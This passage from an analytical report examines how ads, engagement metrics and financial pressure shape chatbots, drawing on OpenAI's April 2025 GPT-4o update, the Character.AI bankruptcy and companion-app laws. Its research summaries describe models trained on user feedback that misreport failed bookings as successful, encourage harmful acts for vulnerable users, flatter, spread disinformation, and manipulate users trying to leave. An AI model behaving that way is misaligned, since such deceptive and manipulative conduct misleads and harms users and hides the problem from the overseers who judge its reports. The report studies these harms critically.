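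Critics doubt that the promises will survive the need for revenue. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that developers already struggle to make models serve people's interests, and asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in ad revenue. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, rewrote the five principles as a cynic might read them. In its version, the fifth says that OpenAI will optimize for "retention, then conversion, then revenue per user".

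That is satire, not evidence, but the argument behind it is sound. At the December pace, ads supplied about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, and at that share the promises cost the company little. They would cost far more if ads supplied half, and by then the company would have staff, advertisers and shareholders who depended on the income. OpenAI wrote the principles itself and can rewrite them. It could make them more credible by letting outside auditors compare answers with and without the advertising system, and by publishing what its teams optimize for.

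Both sides can be right, because ads can pay for a better free service this year and still give the company reasons to make it worse later. Whether to run ads also depends on what else could pay for free users. Altman's original plan of charging the rich to subsidize the rest would give the company less reason to make the service worse, but it needs subscribers willing to pay well above cost, and competition makes those subscribers harder to keep.

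Pressure to show growth, combined with very large spending plans, explains OpenAI's move into advertising better than a shortage of cash. The company had revenue of $20 billion in 2025 and was planning $115 billion of capital spending by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to a wider effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing. By August, the company faced growing pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). Competition may have delayed the ads. PPC Land reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 and directed its resources toward improving ChatGPT, and that the ads arrived after months of delay.

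### Rivals' choices and proposed laws

The large technology groups already earn money from advertising and have extended it to AI.

| Company | Approach to advertising in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads below ChatGPT's answers on the free and Go plans |
| Google | Ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, chosen using both the search and the text of the summary |
| Microsoft | Ads in its Copilot assistant, chosen using the conversation |
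| Meta | Uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize ads across its apps |
| Anthropic | No ads |
| Perplexity | Presents its AI search service as free of ads |

Ji and colleagues describe the practices of Google, Microsoft and Meta. None of these companies needed ads in its AI products to stay solvent, so their choices are better evidence of how an existing ad business influences a company than of how a shortage of money does. Meta's approach also shows that an assistant can serve advertisers without displaying ads, if what people tell the assistant helps the company sell ads elsewhere.

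Anthropic has turned its refusal to run ads into a selling point. It mocked ChatGPT's ads in Super Bowl commercials, and daily.dev reports that its daily users then rose by 11%, though some of them may have come because of the publicity rather than the policy. According to a blog post by Chris Ungureanu, Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run ads in the way they showed.

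Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. Its refusal could still restrain OpenAI, since users who dislike ads can switch to an ad-free service. That restraint would weaken in a bust if ad-free services closed, raised their prices or began to sell ads.

In 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards on advertising and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already withholds ads from accounts that it knows or predicts to belong to people under 18. The bill would make this mandatory for OpenAI and its rivals, regardless of their finances. That would matter most if money became scarce and voluntary rules became expensive to keep.

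The bill would also remove the direct financial reward for keeping teenagers talking to a chatbot. But ad revenue would no longer offset the cost of teenagers' free messages, so companies might offer minors a weaker service or press them to subscribe. Companies would still decide how much advertising to show adults and how far to separate it from answers.

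## How tuning a chatbot for engagement changes its behaviour

OpenAI revises the model behind ChatGPT several times a year. Users' reactions can affect which answers training rewards and which version the company releases. Either influence can make a chatbot more flattering, even if nobody at the company decided that it should be.

### From a business metric to a model's conduct

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Staff start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it on examples of ideal answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each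 one gets.

A small change in these weights can have a large effect. Suppose that a blunt answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has the rest, the totals are

blunt answer = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* is above one-third. Raising the weight on approval from 30% to 40% would therefore reverse what training favors.

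Before a launch, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. Staff compare the versions by users' ratings and how much people use ChatGPT. Picking the version with the best results can change a model's behaviour even if the reward contains no measure of engagement. Suppose a company tests five versions, and the correlation between how often people return to a version and how much it flatters them is 0.3. The version with the highest return rate will then be, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the average version. After five such rounds, each starting from the last winner, the drift would be about 1.7 standard deviations. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, but it has not published the correlation, so the real drift could have been much smaller.

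A company can deliberately optimize a chatbot for engagement by including how often users return in the training reward. It may also move in that direction without intending to, if it keeps whichever versions do best in product tests. A promise not to train for engagement would rule out the first practice but not necessarily the second.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and trained it on more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

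*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important metric at OpenAI by April 2025. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow many versions of the update to a handful. In the A/B tests that followed, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

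The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH praised users too much and did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

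OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, did include a rule that the assistant was there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune reported. But the rule had little effect on the launch decision, which depended on other measurements.

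Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

That version was also too sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. In August, it released a less flattering default model, GPT-5. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they show why excessive agreement can be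 a safety problem.

OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it, partly to justify its valuation to investors, though it was not yet running ads. Pressure to grow therefore explains its interest in user return rates better than a shortage of cash does.

### Usage targets after the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process. These changes are substantial because the old process gave staff no formal way to stop a popular but sycophantic model.

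Usage still mattered in other decisions. OpenAI and MIT researchers had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or distressed people use it more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small. The company set the idea aside and took it up months later, after reports of severe harm.

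The advocacy group Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose ChatGPT's personality.

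The memo is good evidence that competition can make a company reconsider a safer but less popular product, though it is not evidence that OpenAI weakened GPT-5's safeguards to reach the target. OpenAI put off its ads during the "code red" that December, so competition did not push the company toward immediate revenue.

### Experiments on training for approval

It is hard to tell from outside a company how much one reward signal changed a model. Researchers can isolate the effect by training small models themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this mainly with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training. They repeated a simple cycle:

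1. The model answered simulated users, whose part another language model played.
2. The simulated users gave each conversation a positive or negative rating.
3. Training made the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talked to more simulated users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. In therapy-style chats, the model encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings if the model told them so. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

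The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful answers. The trained model gave harmful answers to these users and appropriate ones to almost everyone else. Suppose a harmful answer raises approval by half a point among the vulnerable 2% and lowers it by half a point among the rest. Giving it to everyone would lower average approval by 0.48 points, while giving it only to the vulnerable users would raise the average by 0.01. Training therefore slightly favours singling them out, and a company watching average approval would see almost no change.

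The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model began talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

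Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad conduct, so the study cannot show how often real users reward it. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is small by 2026 standards. Training on longer conversations of up to ten turns did not make the harm significantly worse, perhaps because that training was unstable. The experiment does show that training on user feedback can make a model behave harmfully even if nearly all users give sensible ratings.

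In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience instead of approval from one user. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each message had to stay true to a real product description, candidate biography or news article. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between pairs of messages. In the more successful of two training methods, the models learned from the winning messages and the audience's reasons for choosing them. The table shows how often a trained model beat its untrained version, and the share of its messages that another AI model judged harmful.

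| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
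| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The most striking result is that Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled. If the researchers judged one post for each of their 1,024 test articles, false posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. By the same calculation, Qwen would have made only about four more misleading sales pitches. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and also won more often, so competition for attention does not always reward falsehood.

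The trade-off is less clear-cut than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, which was trained with a different method. The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. In 925 comparisons, human judges preferred the trained Llama's sales text 56% of the time. Tuning an assistant for ad clicks would similarly reward exaggeration.

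### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy is common in commercial models, and it affects people's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

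Three experiments followed, with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated their chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. If people act on those intentions, a company that selects models by how often users return would tend to select the sycophantic one.

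The comparison with a critical chatbot exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would sell such an assistant, and the results could partly reflect how people react to condemnation.

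In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day, or used none. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

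These effects are small, and the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, unlike many commercial products, which people may use for years. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, well above the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it did so mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

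### Limits on the demand for flattery

Other evidence suggests that companies cannot keep attracting people by making a chatbot ever more flattering. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions that involved, for example, investing, sharing money and judging probabilities. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

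The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial view. Yet talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because they also learned something useful. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would move those decisions further apart.

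Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit. People also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again, although this last result is statistically weak. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

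The studies by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues seem to conflict with this one, but all three results could be true. People may prefer some flattery to neutrality or criticism and still dislike a chatbot that overdoes it. They may also want different things from advice about a quarrel and advice about an investment. A company that maximized how often users return would then choose the amount of flattery they like best, which could still be more than is good for them. Revenue pressure might make the company reluctant to flatter them less, as OpenAI's worries about GPT-5's popularity suggest.

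Some users turn against flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online posts, found people who had stopped trusting ChatGPT's evaluations because it approved of everything. They appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions, and other users valued the support. OpenAI reduced "teaser-style" phrasing, which invites further messages by hinting at more to come, in its GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. A company can have a commercial reason to curb such a habit if it annoys people enough to make them leave.

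Stated policies are a weaker restraint. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent does not cover return rates. Its spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This is partly reasonable, since people return to good products, but the HH version also did well on this measure.

There is also evidence that sycophancy mostly has other causes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced it through every stage of training in models whose developers publish the whole process. Sycophancy arose mainly while the models were learning to predict text and during supervised fine-tuning, not in the later stage that uses people's preferences. This weakens the popular theory that models flatter mainly because raters reward flattery. Commercial pressure could still contribute, because developers choose the fine-tuning examples and decide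 whether to correct the result. A public set of preference ratings is also a poor substitute for the live feedback from hundreds of millions of customers that OpenAI added in April 2025.

### When computing is scarce

A shortage of computing capacity can make it too expensive for a company to compete for users' attention. In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its app for making and scrolling through AI-generated videos, while it needed its limited computing capacity for other products. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text. If a clip cost 50 cents to make, for example, and each ad view earned 2.5 cents, 20 people would have to see an ad with the clip to cover the computing cost.

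Sora's closure is evidence that a company under pressure will not keep every product that holds people's attention. It is weaker evidence about a bust, when investors' money would be scarce but computing might become cheap because data centers had lost customers, which could make an app like Sora easier to afford. Text chatbots also cost much less per minute of attention, so a shortage of computing limits them less.

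### How revenue pressure could reach the training signal

For pressure from investors to make a chatbot more sycophantic, four things must be true:

- Extra use has to be worth more to the company than it costs, through ads, renewals or a higher valuation.
- The company has to use ratings, return rates or a similar measure in training or in launch decisions.
- Enough users have to respond to a more flattering version by rating it higher or coming back more often.
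- The company's tests have to miss the problem, or its managers have to overrule the people who notice it.

All four were probably true of the April 2025 update, although OpenAI was not short of money. A bust would make the first more likely at companies that turned to advertising, and could lead managers to overrule more objections if they needed results quickly. It would change little about what users like. A company could interrupt this process by keeping engagement measures out of launch decisions, or by letting a team with no usage targets block a release.

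Outsiders can measure some of this by sending the same messages to each new version of a chatbot, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with different companies' chatbots. They can then check whether it agrees with users more often after a change in the company's finances or business model. By a standard statistical calculation, they would need about 2,400 posts per version to detect a rise from 51% to 55% in how often a model sides with people who behaved badly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives people a way to rate uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement in a chatbot. Its raters easily distinguished chatbots designed to be sycophantic from others, though a gradual change would be harder to spot.

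Detecting harm to a small minority of users would need a different test. Suppose a new version gives harmful answers to vulnerable users 60% of the time instead of 10%, but treats everyone else as before. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%, and testers with typical user profiles would need about 15,000 conversations per version to detect the change reliably. Testers who wrote as vulnerable users would need fewer than 20 per version. Testers could also compare free accounts with ads to paid accounts without them, provided both run the same model.

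Such tests could show that a model had changed, but not why. To link the change to revenue, an auditor would need the company's reward weights, the results of its A/B tests and the reasons its managers gave for each launch. The public knows about the role of return rates in the HH decision only because OpenAI employees described it to reporters.

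## Companion apps, their funding and their design

Companion apps sell a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character, so their makers depend much more on users' feelings toward the chatbot than OpenAI does. Most people use ChatGPT to get something done, and OpenAI can earn money from them even if they feel no warmth toward ChatGPT. Several companion app makers have run short of money, so they offer some evidence of how a bust might change AI products.

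### Many users, few payers

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to explain its finances to the court in a sworn declaration. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The table combines Rijo's figures with those in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on the news site 404 Media's reading of the same declaration.

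| Item | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | 2.8 |
| Advertising, August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Computing, average for January to August | 7.0 |
| Staff pay and benefits, average for January to August | 2.5 |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

At the standard price of $9.99 a month, $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. That share is low but not unusual. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by the advertising firm Deepsee.io that found fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe.

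Computing and staff alone cost over $4 million a month more than the app earned. This shortfall supports the company's statement, reported by Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Character.AI's ads brought in only about 36 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. An extra message from a free user therefore probably lost the company money, although the computing bill also covered subscribers and some training. So the company had little immediate reason to prolong free conversations, unless doing so led people to subscribe.

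Attachment is most valuable when it stops subscribers from leaving. If 10% of them cancel each month, the average subscriber to a $10-a-month app stays for ten months and pays about $100 in total. If affection for a character cuts cancellations to 5%, the total doubles to $200. But over the first six months, the average subscriber pays $53 instead of $47, so a company that needs cash within that time gains little from attachment that builds slowly. It would do better to show more ads or charge for extras immediately.

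### Character.AI before and after the money ran short

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Users could already hold open-ended conversations with characters that other users had created. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after long and intimate exchanges on the app, and his mother brought the first major lawsuit over a death. The company chose the design at issue in that lawsuit during the boom, so a shortage of money cannot explain the choice.

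However, Character.AI was already spending $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024. At that rate, the $150 million it had raised the year before would last 11 months. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. The New York Times reported at the time that most of this money went to buying out shareholders, and this helps explain how Character.AI could be bankrupt two years later.

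Several later changes look like responses to a cash shortage. Character.AI stopped building its own models and adapted free ones from other developers, moved to cheaper chips, and cut staff. It began showing ads in the app in mid-2025 and was exploring a sale or new funding that summer, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. In early 2026 it added in-app purchases. The cuts reduced its computing bill by about half from 2024, but Koebler argues that they also made the product worse. The cuts and the in-app purchases fit the theory that a firm short of money lowers quality and charges its existing users more.

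Yet Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025, while it was losing millions of dollars a month, and eventually ended them. This turned away some of its keenest users, which a company that cared only about next month's revenue would probably not have done. Character.AI faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators, which according to Rijo had also scared away investors. A safety measure may help a company in that position raise money, or at least make the business fit to sell.

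By December the company had found a buyer for its app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims. Together the bids come to about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. The court had not yet approved either deal and was due to hold a hearing on December 7 and 8.

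### Replika, Inflection and smaller apps

The company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and charges for relationship features such as a romantic mode. In early 2023 the app had about 2 million users and 250,000 subscribers, a much larger paying share than Character.AI's. Replika's annual revenue was $24 million to $30 million, according to a rough estimate in Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*.

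In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. That month Luka, Replika's developer, removed erotic role-play worldwide. Distressed subscribers protested, and in March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the removal was about safety. Pressure from regulators and then from paying customers explains the two decisions better than a shortage of money does, since nothing made public suggests that Luka was running out. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025. The company is private and publishes no accounts, so its financial position in late 2026 is unclear.

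Inflection AI had far more money but almost no revenue. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 for Pi, a free chatbot designed to be kind and supportive. In March 2024 it reported that Pi had 6 million monthly users and that conversations averaged 33 minutes. That month, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff in a deal worth about $650 million, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. In August it limited free use of Pi, which was a sensible way to save money because users weren't paying for their long conversations.

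Some smaller companion products have closed. Soulmate, which had attracted people unhappy with Replika's changes, gave its users about a week's notice before shutting down in September 2023. Dot, an app that learned about its user over time, closed in October 2025 because, according to its two founders, their visions had diverged. Embodied, which made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced in December 2024 that it would close because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute.

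### Longer chats and harder goodbyes

Companion app developers were tuning their products for engagement while investment was still plentiful. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a paper from the companion app Chai, describes a system that scored replies by how likely they were to keep the conversation going. The app generated several replies and showed the user the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased retention by more than 30%.

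In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They collected replies to 1,200 goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps, and looked for tactics that might stop a person from leaving. Some characters complained that the user was going too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

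| App | Share of goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

These figures don't consistently match the developers' financial need. Talkie, which belonged to the well-funded Chinese developer MiniMax, used the tactics more often than Character.AI, which was struggling financially. Flourish, an app for improving well-being, never used them, so a friendly chatbot can be built without them. The audit also doesn't show whether anyone chose these replies. A model could learn them from romantic fiction, or from training that rewards long conversations.

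The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. After chatting with a bot, participants said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. Manipulative replies increased the number of messages people sent afterwards by up to 14 times, though this may amount to only a few messages, because someone who has just said goodbye normally sends almost nothing more. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed the conversation more, and some wrote back to object.

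The same tactics made people feel manipulated. They also made people more inclined to leave the app and criticize it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. A company that may soon close has less reason to worry about this, though at Character.AI the extra messages probably cost more than they brought in.

### Loneliness and benefit

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who confide in a chatbot also have a human friend.

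We would expect a link between companion use and loneliness even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, and that half of them use AI companions, compared with 29% of other young people. About 33% of all young people would then use companions, as Gallup found. About 30% of users would be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users, and the entire difference would come from lonely people's greater interest in companions. The difference could remain even if companions made their users less lonely.

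Experiments can separate these explanations, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random. In their month-long study of ChatGPT users, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned people a text or voice version, and either personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. These assignments had small and mixed effects. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to chat, so the worse outcomes among the heaviest users are only a correlation. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it used a general assistant rather than a companion app.

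There is reasonable evidence that AI companions have short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The effect recurred each day for a week, apparently because people felt the chatbot listened to them. A week is too short to show whether users later neglect their friends.

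Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on people's own accounts, so it does not prove that Replika saved lives. But if even a few of those accounts are accurate, a bust that closed such an app would harm some of its users.

### When a companion disappears

For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users of Soulmate around the time it shut down. Some were indifferent, but others described grief like that for a loved one, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another app. People who answer such a survey may be more attached to their companions than most users are. Users were also distressed when Replika removed erotic role-play, and volunteer moderators of a user forum posted suicide-prevention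 resources. This suggests that a large change to a character can hurt people too.

Advance notice of a shutdown helps users by giving them time to save their conversations and say goodbye. A company that spends its last dollar trying to survive may be unable to give much notice. It could reduce the harm by setting aside enough money to pay for a few months of computing, but a struggling company would be tempted to spend that reserve.

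Users also lose control of what they have told the app, because their conversations can be among a bankrupt company's most valuable assets. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general estimated Character.AI held sensitive chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. A judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the newly formed bidder, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

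*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms in November would have moved users' chats without asking for their consent again, and that Character.AI's privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed. The company replied to its critics in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), saying that the buyer would keep running the app and needed the data so that people could continue their chats. It also said that no accounts of users under 18 would transfer. Excluding those accounts is a real concession, although a child who had given a false age would presumably count as an adult.

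### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect on November 5, 2025. It covers systems that remember a user across sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

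California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, defines companion apps more broadly, as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over multiple interactions. It too requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws exempt customer service bots, and California's also exempts some video game characters.

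Neither law bans a manipulative goodbye. An early version of the California bill would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use, but legislators removed that rule. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a few unwanted extra messages would probably not meet that standard.

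A bust would also weaken the threat of lawsuits because, as Shavell showed, a company with few assets has little to lose if it is ordered to pay damages. Requiring operators to carry insurance would help, and the premiums might have made Character.AI's design expensive before any child was hurt. The two state laws also lack rules for how a company should close an app.

### Who would be left after a bust

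*State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) reports that users spent $150 million on companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the amount in the same quarter of 2023. That was about 12% of ChatGPT's quarterly mobile revenue. Because this money comes from users, it would not disappear if investors left, though a recession might reduce it.

The typical companion app earns very little. In mid-2025 the data firm Appfigures counted 337 with revenue and found that the top tenth took 89% of it. If that share applied to the $82 million the apps earned in the first half of the year, the other 300 or so averaged about $5,000 a month each. That could be enough for a single developer renting a cheap model, particularly if a bust lowered the price of computing. New apps also cost little to start, and 128 of the 337 had appeared that year.

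Companies like Character.AI are more exposed to a bust because they have millions of free users and costs that only investors can cover. Some of their users would move to the large general assistants, which can already act as friends, and Meta and xAI offer characters of their own. But large firms do not always want this business. OpenAI, for example, planned an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it.

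A bust would probably concentrate companion use in a few large firms while leaving hundreds of tiny apps in business. The large firms have reputations to protect and enough money to pay damages, though Meta can also use what people tell its characters to sell ads. The small apps are harder to police because a developer earning $5,000 a month can respond to a regulator's letter by closing one app and opening another under a new name. Deepsee.io examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 60% had a store rating that let minors download them.

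## Changes to usage rules on military work and sexual content

A companion app that needs money has to find more paying users or charge its existing ones more. The developer of a general model can also change its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. Armies will pay for AI, as will adults who want erotic conversation, and allowing these uses usually costs much less than training a new model. If scarce money makes companies less careful, looser usage rules should be among the first signs.

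OpenAI, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, when investors were still eager to fund AI. OpenAI later planned to allow erotic chats but shelved the idea, partly because some of its investors disliked it.

### Military rules in 2024 and 2025

The table compares the old and new rules.

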